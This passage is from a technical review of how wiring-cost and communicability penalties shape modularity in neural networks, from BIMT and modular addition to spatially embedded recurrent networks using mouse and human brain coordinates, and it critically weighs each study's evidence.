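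A separate experiment comes closer to the comparison we need, between networks with equally many connections. Liu and colleagues trained networks to compute x₁x₄ + x₂x₃ and x₁x₄ − x₂x₃ with no penalty, with L1, with L1 and distance, with L1 and swapping, and with all three together (BIMT). They then deleted weights and biases from the smallest upwards, recording the test loss against the number remaining. BIMT and the distance penalty without swapping did best, and both beat plain L1, so distance helped networks of equal size keep their accuracy. The curves don't measure modularity, for which Liu and colleagues relied on diagrams. In these, only BIMT produced two clearly parallel modules.

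It is still unclear whether the extra step of swapping neurons is essential. *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* points out that earlier attempts to get modules from connection costs needed a further regularisation or optimisation technique before any modules appeared. Zhang and colleagues, however, kept neurons at fixed positions in sparse networks and found that controlling the wiring cost improved performance on a wide range of tasks and could promote task-specific structural modules. But their method also changes which connections exist during training, which is arguably another such technique.

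### Three branches that need each other

Removing branch A from the modular-addition network cut its accuracy from 100% to 15.25%. Removing branch B instead cut it to 29.33%, and removing branch C cut it to 33.67%. Random guessing would give 1.7%.

These losses are too large for the branches to be dividing the work among themselves. If each branch handled its own share of the sums, the three losses would add up to at most 100 percentage points, but they add up to about 222.

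Liu and colleagues' comparison with majority voting doesn't fit the knock-out results if taken literally. If three voters are each reliable, removing one should hardly change accuracy, because the other two still form a majority. The results fit better with a vote in which every branch gives some support to each of the 59 possible answers, and only the total support identifies the right one.

Research on modular addition makes this version plausible. As *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) summarises the earlier work, trained networks give each candidate answer c a score that is a sum over a few frequencies k:

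score(c) = Σ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

where p is the modulus. Every term is largest at the correct answer. With p = 59 and only k = 1, the correct answer scores 1 and its nearest rivals 0.994, so a little noise is enough to cause a mistake. If the network also uses k = 8, the correct answer scores 2 and the best rival about 1.68. A rival that does well at one frequency usually does badly at another.

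In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) worked out where the noise comes from. They trained a network with 512 hidden neurons to add modulo 23. Each neuron settled on one frequency, and its output contained the useful cosine plus unwanted terms that depended on the neuron's phase, the point at which its wave starts. These terms largely cancel across many neurons with evenly spread phases. He and colleagues call this majority voting too, and in their version no single neuron's output is reliable on its own.

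In the BIMT network, the embeddings that feed branches A and B form circles, as expected if each branch relied on a single frequency. Branch C has a more complicated, bow-tie shape. The network is also far sparser than the one with 512 neurons, so it probably has fewer spare neurons to cancel the noise when a branch disappears. The penalty may therefore have removed the redundancy that would have made the voting robust. The amount of redundancy seems to depend on training. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, two networks trained to add modulo 31 both relied on a small set of frequencies, but one spread its dependence over more frequencies than the other.

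These branches are structural modules, visible in the diagram, but they will disappoint a researcher who hopes to inspect or delete one ability at a time. No branch is a separate ability that one could remove while keeping the rest, and understanding one branch doesn't explain how the network gets even one sum right.

Separation on this task doesn't require geometry either. Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Training of Neural Networks aids Interpretability*, divided the neurons of each layer into equal groups before training and rewarded the network for keeping its weights inside them. The reward was

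C = (sum of squared weights inside groups) / (sum of all squared weights)

A one-layer transformer trained in this way solved modular addition completely, and all of its components became fully separable. The groups were chosen arbitrarily, which does no harm because the neurons in a layer are interchangeable at the start. Unlike BIMT, this method directly guarantees that little information passes between groups. However, the researcher has to choose the number and size of the groups, which may not match any natural division of the task.

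### Different starts, different modules

A module would be more informative if it appeared every time a network was trained on the same task. Liu and colleagues tested this with modular addition by adding random noise to the initial weights. Noise with a standard deviation of one millionth made the network quite different between the second hidden layer and the output, although the modules stayed mostly in the same places. They suspect that training passes through many branching points, where a tiny difference determines which way it goes.

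Entirely new random initialisations changed the pattern of modules more, but some features recurred. Many networks contained copies of a small motif in which three neurons in one layer feed a single neuron in the next, and the number of modules was usually odd. Liu and colleagues take the odd number as evidence of voting, since an odd number of voters can't tie. This evidence is weak if the branches add up graded scores, because exact ties would then be very rare.

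The journal version lists this sensitivity as one of the method's two major concerns, along with scalability. Liu and colleagues suggest that a theory of equivalent networks might show which differences are superficial. Until such a theory exists, an account of one trained network's modules may not apply to another network trained on the same data.

### Does it help automated interpretation?

Most of these results rest on a person looking at a diagram, which is only practical for small networks. Nainani (2024), in *Evaluating Brain-Inspired Modular Training in Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, asked whether BIMT also helps an automated search for circuits, which are small parts of the network that are each responsible for one behaviour.

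Nainani trained MNIST classifiers in five ways and searched each for a circuit that detects closed circles. For this search, Nainani used activation patching, running the network on an 8, which has closed circles, and on a 3, which has a similar shape but no closed circles. The method then copies one neuron's activity at a time from the 8 run into the 3 run and measures how far the output moves toward the output for an 8. The neurons with the largest effect in each layer form the circuit. A second search, for a circuit that detects straight lines, used pairs such as 4 and 9.

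The table shows how far each circuit's output was from the full network's (lower is better) and how many seconds the search took. The margins are 95% confidence intervals over 50 samples of 500 images.

| Training | Circles: mismatch | Circles: seconds | Lines: mismatch | Lines: seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIMT | 1.27 ± 0.18 | 93.8 | 1.33 ± 0.30 | 84.5 |
| L1 and distance | 1.80 ± 0.29 | 94.3 | 1.47 ± 0.32 | 86.5 |
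| L1 and swapping | 1.95 ± 0.28 | 94.8 | 1.69 ± 0.38 | 86.9 |
| L1 only | 2.34 ± 0.49 | 94.3 | 1.38 ± 0.27 | 86.1 |
| No penalty | 8.94 ± 1.98 | 95.4 | 7.12 ± 1.59 | 86.5 |

BIMT clearly outperforms plain L1 for circles, but the two are within error of each other for straight lines. Even for circles, the practical difference was small. The BIMT circuit correctly classified 97.04% of images of 3s and 8s, and the L1 circuit 96.08%. The largest improvement again comes from adding an L1 penalty to a network trained without one. Part of that improvement may be an artefact, because the mismatch is an absolute distance between outputs, and networks with smaller weights tend to have smaller outputs.

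The measured times offer little support for Nainani's conclusion that BIMT significantly improves the efficiency of circuit discovery. BIMT was faster than L1 by 0.6% for circles and 1.8% for lines, and the largest gap between BIMT and any other network in the lines test was 2.7%. Once trained, the BIMT network also took 1.7% longer than the L1 network to classify images (65.77 seconds against 64.65 per 500,000 images). Distances and swaps are used only in training, so that gap may be measurement noise, and BIMT's lead over L1 in discovery time is about as small.

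The BIMT circuits were also sparser. About 1.4% of the connections remained in the circle circuit, compared with 4.5% under L1. This makes the BIMT circuits easier to read, but it also means the comparison doesn't hold sparsity constant. Nainani also worries that when the approach squeezes a network into very few neurons, each neuron may respond to a mixture of unrelated things, in which case a small circuit wouldn't be interpretable.

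Training was more expensive. The versions with swapping needed almost 1.5 times as much memory as the others and took much longer to train.

### Modules for moving left, right, up and down

Most work on connection costs has used feedforward networks, as *Pruning Increases Orderedness in Recurrent Computation* (2025) observes, but Liu and colleagues extended BIMT to recurrent networks in *Growing Brains*. The most substantial later application is in reinforcement learning, where a network learns from rewards which actions to choose. In *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*, Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025) trained agents to move through small grids, either to reach one of two keys or to reach a goal while avoiding moving obstacles. One version of the grid was three-dimensional. The networks that chose the actions had two hidden layers of 32 neurons.

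They changed the penalty on each weight to

log(1 + (d − 0.95)|w|)

Neighbouring layers are one unit apart, so the shortest connections are penalised very little. The logarithm encourages sparsity more strongly than an L1 penalty, because it penalises two weights of size 1 more than a single weight of size 2 over the same distance. Swapping worked much as in BIMT. After the main training, Soligo and colleagues deleted the weakest connections and trained the rest without the penalty.

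The networks split into modules for the different axes of movement, and swapping lined up each axis's coordinates with the actions along that axis. Soligo and colleagues tested the modules by disabling them, setting all the weights in a module to −50. This cut forward and backward moves by 83% in one network, and up and down moves by 95% in another. In the obstacle tasks, the proportion of actions that ended in failure did not rise, so the remaining modules still produced sensible decisions, unlike the modular-addition branches.

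The task probably explains much of the difference. Moving left or right to a goal requires little information about the goal's height, so the problem divides along its axes. But which key to fetch matters for both axes, and both modules kept using that input however strong the penalty was. The separation was also less even in a network with a weaker penalty, where disabling one module cut its moves by 91% and disabling the other cut its moves by only 42%.

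At the penalty strength where modules first appeared, the average reward had dropped by 11.4% and 12.5% in the two obstacle tasks and by 0.8% in the key task, but the networks had at least about 90% fewer parameters. Training took 17% longer, mostly because of the penalty itself, whereas in Nainani's tests swapping was the main cause of delay.

Soligo and colleagues also found that a standard algorithm for maximising Q often split a visible module. Q estimates chance connections as if any two neurons could connect, but in a layered network only neurons in adjacent layers can. A module that runs from input to output therefore appears too sparsely connected to count as one group. The Q scores of the layered networks in *Seeing Is Believing* are open to the same objection. Soligo and colleagues switched to two other measures: isolation, the share of a module's weights that stay inside it, and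 the agreement between groups found from the weights and groups found from correlated activity.

With these measures, they tested distance and swapping separately, comparing networks that earned equal rewards. Both raised isolation, but by less under strong penalties, where sparsity alone already separates the pathways. Only distance raised the agreement between wiring and activity. At a given reward, distance without swapping also left the networks less sparse, so the better agreement can't simply result from having fewer connections.

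## Recurrent networks that pay for distance and communicability

Liu and colleagues had to move neurons during training to get clear modules. In the same year, *Spatially embedded recurrent neural networks reveal widespread links* (Achterberg, Akarca and colleagues, 2023) introduced recurrent networks whose neurons stay in place. The penalty on a connection is larger if the connection is long, and also if the two neurons it joins can already communicate easily.

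Their main interest was the brain. In the announcement from the MRC Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit in Cambridge, Achterberg says that considering both how the brain solves problems and its need to save resources can help explain why brains look the way they do.

The recurrent layer has 100 neurons, one at each point of a 5 × 5 × 4 grid. Training minimises

total loss = task loss + λ Σ |w| d c

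The sum runs over all recurrent connections, where w is the weight of the connection, d is the straight-line distance between its two neurons and c is their communicability. Without c, the sum would be the wiring cost. Nearest neighbours are one unit apart and opposite corners about 6.4, so at equal communicability the longest connection adds about 6.4 times as much to the sum per unit of weight as the shortest.

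The inputs feed every neuron directly, and the outputs read from every neuron. The penalty leaves out these connections, which have no length. Information can therefore reach any part of the grid without adding to the penalty, and this affects what the modules might be doing.

### Counting every route between two neurons

A direct connection is only one way for a signal to get from one neuron to another. Communicability counts all the ways. Andreotti, Jann and colleagues (2014), in *Validation of Network Communicability Metrics for the Analysis of Brain Structural Networks*, trace the measure to Estrada and Hatano in 2008, and its extension to connections of unequal weight to Crofts and Higham in 2009. In matrix form it is

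C = I + M + M²/2! + M³/3! + … = e^M, with M_ij = |w_ij| / √(s_i s_j)

Here s_i is the strength of neuron i, the sum of the absolute weights of its connections. M holds the direct connections, M² the routes of two steps, M³ the routes of three steps, and so on. Routes may pass through the same neuron more than once. Dividing by 2, 6, 24 and so on makes short routes count most. Seguin, Tian and Zalesky (2020) explain in *Network communication models improve the behavioral and functional predictive utility* that dividing by the strengths keeps neurons with very strong connections from dominating the result.

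In a chain of three neurons joined by two links of weight 1, the neurons' strengths are 1, 2 and 1, so each link has an M of 1/√2, or about 0.707. Between two linked neurons, the direct route contributes 0.707, three-step routes contribute 0.707/6 = 0.118, and longer routes add about 0.006, for a total of 0.83. The two end neurons have no direct link. Their two-step route contributes 0.5/2 = 0.25 and longer routes add about 0.02, for a total of 0.27.

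In this chain, only the two links add to the penalty. The ends have a communicability of 0.27, but it doesn't count because the weight between them is zero.

### Which connections become expensive

Communicability between two linked neurons is high if the link makes up a large share of both neurons' strength, or if strong indirect paths also connect them. In the earlier example of two triangles joined by a single bridge, A3–B1, if all seven connections have a weight and a length of 1, communicability is 0.38 across the bridge and between 0.57 and 0.64 along the sides of the triangles. The bridge therefore receives the smallest penalty.

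The next table shows what happens to the whole penalty when one connection disappears, counting each connection once.

| Connections | L1 penalty | Weight × communicability |
|---|---|---|
| All seven | 7 | 3.94 |
| Without the bridge A3–B1 | 6 | 4.22 |
| Without the side A1–A2 | 6 | 3.49 |

Removing the A1–A2 connection lowers an L1 penalty by the same amount as removing the bridge between A3 and B1. Removing A1–A2 also lowers the communicability penalty, although A1 and A2 can still reach each other through A3. Removing the bridge raises the communicability penalty, because the remaining connections of A3 and B1 then make up a larger share of those neurons' strength. The combined penalty also includes distance, so removing the bridge lowers it if the bridge is longer than about 1.7 units.

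*Harnessing cortical geometry, wiring, and function as inductive biases* (Shakiba, Rokni and colleagues, 2026) reuses the penalty and describes it as encouraging wiring that saves space and still communicates efficiently. Penalizing communicability can have this effect because the penalty applies only where there is a direct connection, and it is heaviest on connections that duplicate other routes. A network that must keep its total penalty low does better to drop those connections and keep the ones that link otherwise separate parts.

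In this example, communicability discourages connections inside the groups and protects the one between them, so any push toward modules has to come mainly from the distance penalty. However, six neurons with equal weights are a poor guide to a trained network of 100, and Andreotti and colleagues warn that communicability is not straightforward to interpret even in real brain networks.

### A task with a memory and a choice

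The task is to navigate a single move toward a goal. For 20 time steps, the network sees the goal in one of the four corners of a 3 × 3 grid. The goal then disappears for 10 time steps. For another 20, the network sees two possible moves and must pick the one that leads closer to the goal. Random guessing among the four directions would be right 25% of the time.

Achterberg and colleagues trained 1,000 networks with the new penalty and 1,000 with an L1 penalty as a baseline. The spatially embedded networks became more modular than the baseline and were small-world, combining dense local clusters with short paths across the whole network. Neurons with similar functions ended up near each other, and single neurons responded to several variables at once (mixed selectivity). Primate cortex has all of these features, and Achterberg and colleagues argue that their appearing together suggests a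 common cause in basic biological optimisation.

The first two results are the weakest evidence for a division of labour, because purely local wiring would produce both, just as it gave the ring of 100 neurons a high Q. If every neuron on the 5 × 5 × 4 grid connected to all neurons within 1.5 units, the network would use 603 of the 4,950 possible pairs, or 12%. Dividing the grid into eight blocks would then give a Q of about 0.46, which is higher than usual for large random networks with about as many connections per neuron.

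The same grid would also count as a small-world network. At least 39% of the pairs of a neuron's neighbours are connected to each other, against 12% in a random network of equal density, and no two neurons are more than six steps apart. Beating the L1 baseline on these scores shows that distance changed the wiring, but does not show whether the clusters correspond to anything in the task.

The spatial clustering of similar neurons is more informative because it involves function. Neurons don't move, so similar ones can end up close together only if training gives neighbours similar roles. Premise 3, that training can find the lower-penalty arrangement, therefore holds at least partly, even without swaps. But some of the similarity may arise simply because strongly connected neurons drive each other, which tends to make their activity alike whether or not they have the same role.

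### Mixed selectivity and the hope of one job per module

Mixed selectivity is a problem for researchers who hope that each module will have one function. A neuron with pure selectivity might respond only to the goal, or only to the available moves. A neuron with mixed selectivity might be most active when the goal is on the left and a move to the left is available. Neighbouring neurons can have very similar sensitivities to the goal and to the available moves even when each neuron responds to both.

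So a region can be compact, strongly connected internally and made of similar neurons, and still encode all the information the network represents. Silencing it would damage both memory for the goal and the comparison of options. Achterberg and colleagues count this mixed code as a success because cortex uses one and it is energetically efficient, but it would not suit someone who wants to inspect or delete a single ability.

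Much of this probably comes from the task. The correct move depends on both the goal and the options, so the network has to combine them somewhere, and neurons that respond to the combination help it do that. The task also requires only one answer, so a network that loses its memory of the goal can't choose correctly, even if it still encodes the options well. The experiment therefore doesn't test a second ability that a lesion could leave intact, and it only weakly satisfies premise 1, that the parts of the task need little information from each other.

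Because the input and output connections are unpenalized, every neuron can receive the goal and the options directly, so each cluster could in principle store the goal, compare the options and contribute to the answer. The clusters would then instead be partial copies of each other, somewhat like the three branches of the network that adds modulo 59. The wiring scores do not distinguish such copies from specialists.

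### Modular networks with concentrated weights

Achterberg and Akarca later led a study of what kind of modularity the penalty produces. Sheeran, Ham and colleagues (2024), in *Spatial embedding promotes a specific form of modularity with low entropy*, trained four groups of networks, again with 100 recurrent neurons on the same grid:

| Group | Penalty |
|---|---|
| L1 | Σ \|w\| |
| Distance only | Σ \|w\| d |
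| Communicability only | Σ \|w\| c |
| Distance and communicability | Σ \|w\| d c |

Each group had 1,000 rate networks, whose neurons pass on graded numbers, and 100 spiking networks, whose neurons send brief pulses as biological ones do. The penalty's strength increased gradually from network to network. The rate networks did the memory and choice task. The spiking networks had to recognise spoken digits from zero to nine in English and German (20 classes). Sheeran and colleagues report on networks that reached more than 90% accuracy on the memory and choice task or more than 45% on the digits, where guessing gives 5%.

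In both settings, the networks with the combined penalty had a higher Q than the L1 networks. This is a useful replication because the tasks and the type of neuron differ. It also suggests that the modularity comes more from the penalty than from the task, as one would expect if local wiring caused it.

The new measure in the study was weight entropy. To compute it, one turns weights into shares, so that p_ij is the share of a neuron's total weight carried by one connection, and averages over the N neurons:

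H = −(1/N) Σ p_ij log₂ p_ij

A neuron with four equal connections has an entropy of 2 bits, and one with equal connections to all 99 other neurons has an entropy of 6.6 bits. If one of the four connections has 85% of the weight and the others have 5% each, the entropy drops to about 0.85 bits. Low entropy means a few connections have most of the weight. Entropy does not depend on which neurons those connections join, so it measures something different from Q.

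Entropy fell further in the spatially embedded networks than in the L1 networks in both settings. Across the spatially embedded networks, entropy decreased roughly linearly with Q. L1 networks could also become modular, but those that did kept a high entropy. Sheeran and colleagues conclude that L1 training allows many kinds of modular network, while spatial embedding restricts training to a small and specific range of them.

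The evidence supports "specific" better than "small". Entropy measures how concentrated the weights are within one network. A thousand networks could each have highly concentrated weights, but in a thousand different patterns. Showing that the range is small would require comparing the trained networks with each other.

The networks do share a tendency toward short connections. A connection's share of the weight correlated with its length at −0.43 halfway through training and −0.28 at the end, while the L1 networks showed no such relationship. A linear fit on length therefore accounts for about 18% of the variation halfway through training and 8% at the end. Sheeran and colleagues call the resulting structure readily interpretable given the constraints. That is true of the general pattern, but most of the variation between individual connections remains unexplained, and the task presumably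 accounts for some of it.

Sparsity is a possible confounder here too, because removing weak connections lowers entropy under any penalty. Sheeran and colleagues plotted entropy against each network's total weight, and sparse networks with the combined penalty had much lower entropy than L1 networks. This comparison only partly controls for sparsity, because two networks with the same total weight can still have different numbers of connections.

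The penalty also affected how activity develops over time. The eigenvalues of the recurrent weight matrix describe whether patterns of activity grow, fade or oscillate from one step to the next. In the spatially embedded networks, the largest eigenvalue was smaller and the eigenvalues varied more, which suggests a wider range of time scales. The eigenvalues also moved toward the real axis, where activity no longer cycles smoothly through a series of patterns.

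Sheeran and colleagues attribute this to symmetry. The distance between two neurons is the same in both directions, so the weights may become symmetric, and symmetric matrices have only real eigenvalues. This explanation is incomplete, because equal penalties on two connections don't force their weights to be equal. For example, two neurons joined by weights of 0.5 in both directions have eigenvalues of 0.5 and −0.5. Changing one of the weights to −0.5 leaves the penalty the same but makes the eigenvalues imaginary.

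All of these networks are small, as Sheeran and colleagues acknowledge; *Paying the price for reach* (2025) takes up the effect of network size.

### What each factor adds

Comparing the four groups should separate the effects of distance and communicability. In Sheeran and colleagues' most telling result, networks with only the distance penalty reached the lowest weight entropy of any group. Weights can therefore become concentrated without the communicability term, and adding it seems to spread them out again.

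A possible reason, based on the formula, is that spreading a neuron's weight over more connections lowers the communicability penalty per unit of weight, which does not happen with a plain distance penalty. Two neurons connected only to each other have a communicability of 1.18, whatever the weight of the connection. Each pair has 0.70 in a triangle with equal weights, and about 0.017 in a network of 100 neurons all connected with equal weights. This is only a tendency, since the task and the distances also determine where the weights go.

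Shakiba and colleagues mainly studied networks with positions measured in mouse cortex. Rovný, Akarca and colleagues (2024) had earlier used positions from the human brain in *Connectome-constrained spatially embedded recurrent neural networks*. Shakiba and colleagues also provide a second comparison of penalties, using networks of 312 neurons on an artificial grid. They trained these networks with three penalties (L1, distance, and distance with communicability), in 20 runs each. The first task was the same memory and choice task as before. The second required judging a noisy stimulus, and the third required remembering whether to respond.

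| Grid networks | L1 | Distance | Distance and communicability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, memory and choice | 62.5% | 62.8% | 62.4% |
| Accuracy, other two tasks | about 50% | about 50% | about 50% |
| Entropy of weight values | about 3 to 6 | about 0.6 to 1.5 | about 0.02 to 0.6 |
| Small-world score | near 1 | near 1 | about 1.5 to 2.5 |

The small-world score is the network's clustering divided by its path length, each measured relative to random networks. A score above 1 counts as small-world. On this evidence, the distance penalty produces small-world networks only when combined with communicability, and the combination produces the lowest entropy, which apparently contradicts Sheeran and colleagues.

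This is weak evidence. The networks hardly learned. Their accuracy was 62% on the first task, far below the 90% that Sheeran and colleagues required, and 50%, which is chance, on the other two. The two papers also define entropy differently. Shakiba and colleagues measure how widely the weight values are spread, so a network in which nearly every weight has shrunk to zero scores very low, regardless of which connections remain.

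A less obvious problem is that the strength of the penalty differs between versions. Shakiba and colleagues used λ = 0.3 for all of them, after pilot experiments. In a network of 312 neurons with equal connections, the communicability of any pair is only about 0.0055, so multiplying by it makes the penalty about 180 times weaker than distance alone at the start of training. With mouse coordinates, random starting weights and the distance penalty alone, the networks stayed at chance on the last two tasks. Adding communicability raised accuracy to 81% and 94% and Q to about 0.4 to 0.5. It may have helped there mostly by weakening the penalty enough for the networks to learn. A fair test would adjust λ until the versions ended up with the same number of connections.

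### Charging for routes that reach the output

The communicability factor accounts for routes, but it still penalises individual connections and treats all routes through the recurrent layer alike. Sharma, Goodman and Akarca (2026), in *Unifying Dynamical Systems and Graph Theory to Mechanistically Understand Computation*, penalise the routes themselves. They argue that structural modules become functional ones only if routes through the network stay within the modules, because a single strong connection between two modules can spread information from one throughout the other.

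Sharma and colleagues trained small recurrent networks, with 16 inputs, 16 recurrent neurons and 16 outputs, under an L1 penalty. In the simplest task, the inputs form four groups of noisy signals, and the network must output the average of each group. The best solution keeps the groups separate. When they added up all the routes from each input to each output, the result correlated with that solution at 0.99, but the recurrent weights correlated with it at only 0.24 and showed no clear blocks.

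The recurrent layer's poor correlation with the best solution does not establish functional separation without structural modules, because the recurrent neurons, unlike the inputs and outputs, have no fixed order (permutation symmetry). A recurrent layer with four perfect modules would also correlate poorly if its neurons were in a scrambled order. A score that ignores order, such as Q, would show whether the modules were there.

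The second part of the study penalized the total strength of the routes from inputs to outputs, counting longer routes less. Unlike communicability, which uses absolute weights, this sum keeps the weights' signs, so a positive and a negative route between the same two neurons cancel. On both tasks that Sharma and colleagues tried, the best networks trained this way had lower test errors than the best L1 networks, and strong penalties harmed them less. They had larger weights than the L1 networks but weaker routes overall.

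This penalty directly targets the flow of information between the parts of a task, which functional modules have to limit. It doesn't use positions. However, Sharma and colleagues chose tasks with clear groups, and they leave open whether the advantage over L1 would hold on more natural tasks where the groups are harder to find.

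## Choosing the geometry: grids, measured brain coordinates and learned positions

Any penalty on connection length depends on the distances between neurons, which the researcher chooses. On the 5 × 5 × 4 grid used by Achterberg and colleagues, the two most distant of the 100 neurons are 6.4 units apart. If the neurons were arranged in a single row, the two most distant would be 99 units apart, and the penalty would remove far more connections with the same λ.

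Placing neurons on a grid assumes that longer connections should be penalized more, but not that any neuron belongs in a particular place. If every neuron can receive all the inputs and reach all the outputs, and the starting weights are random, assigning the neurons to different grid points just renames them. Only the overall shape and scale of the layout can then affect the result.

Positions measured in a brain can add more if the neurons also have anatomical identities, for example if only those in visual areas receive the image. Researchers still have to choose how to measure distance and how to penalise it. Sevenster, Thrivikraman and colleagues (2025), in *Cortically-Embedded RNNs for integration of cortex-wide neuroscience data*, placed units at the centres of macaque or human cortical areas and measured distance along the folded surface, where two areas on opposite sides of a fold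 can be far apart even if they are close in a straight line. In real cortex, connection strength falls exponentially with distance. The networks reproduced this with a distance penalty based on squared weights, but not with one based on absolute weights. A plausible reason is that a penalty on absolute weights cuts weak long connections to zero, while a squared penalty only shrinks them.

Learning the positions spares the researcher the choice of a layout, but then something has to keep the neurons apart.

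### Forbidding long connections

A hard local mask is the limiting case of a length penalty, with no penalty for connections up to some distance d and an infinite penalty for longer ones. In *Winning the lottery with neural connectivity constraints*, Khona, Chandra and colleagues (2022) put recurrent neurons on a two-dimensional sheet and reset every connection longer than d to zero after each training step. They trained the networks on Mod-Cog, a set of 84 short tasks that involve memory, timing and sequences. The table shows accuracy after 10,000 training steps.

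| Recurrent network | Nonzero recurrent weights | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Local mask, 2,500 neurons, d = 6 | 282,000 | 79.9% |
| Local mask, 2,500 neurons, d = 10 | 792,000 | 81.5% |
| Fully connected, 2,500 neurons | 6,250,000 | 71% |
| Fully connected, 676 neurons | 457,000 | 69% |
| Best L1 penalty, 2,500 neurons | 687,000 | 73% |

Random sparse networks with the same number of incoming connections per neuron did almost as well, so most of the gain seems to come from fixing a sparse set of connections before training, not from locality.

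The mask also gives the network a high Q before training. The number of weights at d = 6 corresponds to 112 neighbours per neuron plus a self-connection, which implies that opposite edges of the sheet are joined and that every neuron has the same surroundings. If all the weights are equal, dividing this sheet into four equal squares gives a Q of about 0.55.

At d = 0, each neuron connects only to itself, so the recurrent layer can't contain structural modules. Khona and colleagues found that such networks could still learn an older set of 20 cognitive tasks, though they failed on Mod-Cog, staying below 50%. When they grouped the neurons by how their activity varied across the 20 tasks, they found 12 specialised clusters. The likely cause is the input weights, since the signals specifying the task were correlated for tasks with shared parts. Neurons can therefore look specialised even when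 geometry and connections between neurons play no part.

### Positions from mouse cortex

Shakiba and colleagues asked whether measured positions work better than a grid. They used data from mouse visual cortex, where earlier researchers had recorded neurons' activity and mapped their connections with an electron microscope. Each of the 312 recurrent neurons in their main networks stood for a real one. The networks could differ in three ways:

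- **Coordinates.** The neurons had either their measured positions or random places on a 12 × 13 × 2 grid.
- **Wiring.** Some versions had an extra penalty that pushed the distribution of communicability values toward that of the real connections. This did not specify which neurons should connect.
- **Functional initialisation.** Some networks started with random positive weights multiplied by two measures of how closely each pair's recorded activity was related. The others started from a standard random matrix.

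The tasks were the memory and choice task, the noisy stimulus task, and the task of remembering whether to respond. The table gives average accuracy over 20 runs. "Communicability" means the penalty on the product of distance and communicability, and "real wiring" means a distance penalty plus the extra penalty just described.

| Starting weights | Positions | Penalty | Memory and choice | Noisy stimulus | Respond or not |
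|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Grid | Communicability | 62.4% | about 50% | about 50% |
| Random | Measured | Communicability | 62.8% | 81.2% | 93.9% |
| Random | Measured | Distance only | 78.7% | about 50% | about 50% |
| Random | Measured | Real wiring | 75.8% | about 50% | about 50% |
| Functional | Grid | Real wiring | 96.3% | 86.2% | 92.7% |
| Functional | Measured | Real wiring | 98.5% | 88.0% | 95.1% |
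| Functional | Measured | Communicability | 91.7% | 86.5% | 94.8% |
| Functional, shuffled | Measured | Communicability | 95.0% | 86.6% | 95.1% |

Functional initialisation helped most. Measured coordinates helped networks that started from random weights, but made no significant difference on any task in networks with functional initialisation. Shakiba and colleagues call the benefit of measured coordinates robust, which is too strong given that it disappears in their best networks. The real wiring did little without functional initialisation. The pattern was broadly the same in two other samples of cortex, with 160 and 70 neurons.

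Even the benefit for random starting weights may have little to do with cortical anatomy. The researchers rescaled the measured coordinates to run from 0 to 1 along each axis. Points spread evenly through a cube of that size are about 0.66 apart on average. If neighbours on the grid were still a distance of 1 apart, as in the original spatially embedded networks, the grid's average distance would be about 6.6 and the penalty roughly ten times stronger at the same λ. In that case, the grid networks may have failed because the penalty was too strong for them to learn. Rescaling each axis separately also turns a thin slab of cortex into a cube, so distances in the network are no longer proportional to the real ones.

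The benefit is easier to attribute to the functional weights, though it isn't clear which of their properties matters. They were all positive, whereas a standard random matrix of this kind has both positive and negative weights. When Shakiba and colleagues allowed only positive recurrent weights, every network with random starting weights fell to about chance, while those that started with functional weights still learned.

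Two further controls are hard to reconcile. Shuffling the functional weights did not hurt performance (last row of the table), but when the researchers drew new values from the same distribution, the version with measured coordinates and communicability fell to 65% on the first task and to chance on the others. Shuffling individual weights at random should have given much the same result as drawing new ones. The shuffle may instead have reordered whole neurons, which would preserve the pattern of weights among them and change only their positions. Performance would then depend on that pattern but not on how it matched the neurons' positions.

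### Positions from the human brain

The clearest test of a measured geometry comes from Beyh, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric constraints and cognitive inputs jointly shape emergent brain dynamics and topology*. Their networks had 100 neurons, one for each region of the left half of the human cortex. The task was to remember a stimulus and respond only when the same one reappeared among three test stimuli. Beyh and colleagues trained 100 networks of each of three kinds:

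| | Unconstrained | Masked | Masked and spatially embedded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where inputs and outputs attach | All regions | 14 visual regions in, 27 default-mode regions out | As in the masked networks |
| Final accuracy | 92.0% | 74.3% | 75.9% |
| Training epochs needed | 4,019 | 21,150 | 11,729 |
| Score for predicting brain activity | about 0 | about 0 | 5.54 |

The default-mode regions belong to association cortex, far from the primary sensory areas. Here "masked" refers only to the inputs and outputs, since the recurrent connections could have any length.

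The spatial penalty was not a wiring cost. Beyh and colleagues gave each pair of regions a proximity S, equal to 1 minus their distance divided by the average distance. All three kinds of network had an ordinary penalty on large weights, and the spatially embedded ones also had

λ[1 − r(W, S)]

where r is the correlation between the recurrent weights W and the proximities. This term is lowest when nearby regions have high weights and distant regions have low ones, and negative weights count as low. A pair at twice the average distance has S = −1, so a strong inhibitory connection between them can reduce the penalty. It would increase a wiring cost, which depends on the absolute weight.

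The scores in the last row compare each network's activity with functional MRI (fMRI) recordings, which track changes in blood oxygen, from 100 people doing a different memory task. The researchers extracted the five main patterns of activity from each network and measured how much of the brain activity these patterns could account for. A score of 5.54 means the network's patterns did better than random sets of five patterns by 5.54 standard deviations.

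Activity in cortex varies smoothly from place to place, so any penalty that makes neighbours alike might produce a good score. To test this, Beyh and colleagues rotated the positions of the regions over the surface of the cortex in 200 ways. This kept the layout smooth but put regions in the wrong places, and the visual regions still received the input. They trained five new networks for each rotation, 1,000 in all. The average score was 3.42, so the rotated layouts kept about 60% of the advantage over random patterns. None of them predicted brain activity as well as the real layout, which scored 3.67 standard deviations above their average.

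The true arrangement therefore matters for predicting brain activity, although smoothness alone accounts for most of the effect. Much of the prediction also didn't depend on the task. When the researchers fed noise into the trained networks, the patterns common to noise and task scored 3.79, those unique to the task scored 1.97, and those unique to noise scored no better than chance.

However, resemblance to the brain's geometry was not sufficient. Early in training, the weights came to match the proximities closely while accuracy was still zero, and the match weakened as the networks learned the task. At the same moderate level of resemblance, the prediction score was about 1.5 early in training and 6.3 later.

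This design tests more than using measured positions alone would. Rovný and colleagues used the coordinates of 246 human brain regions and matched the distribution of communicability to that of one person's connections. Their networks solved the memory and choice task perfectly, but they compared them with a network that had no spatial or topological constraints, so we can't tell whether the human positions mattered.

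### Learning positions under a length penalty

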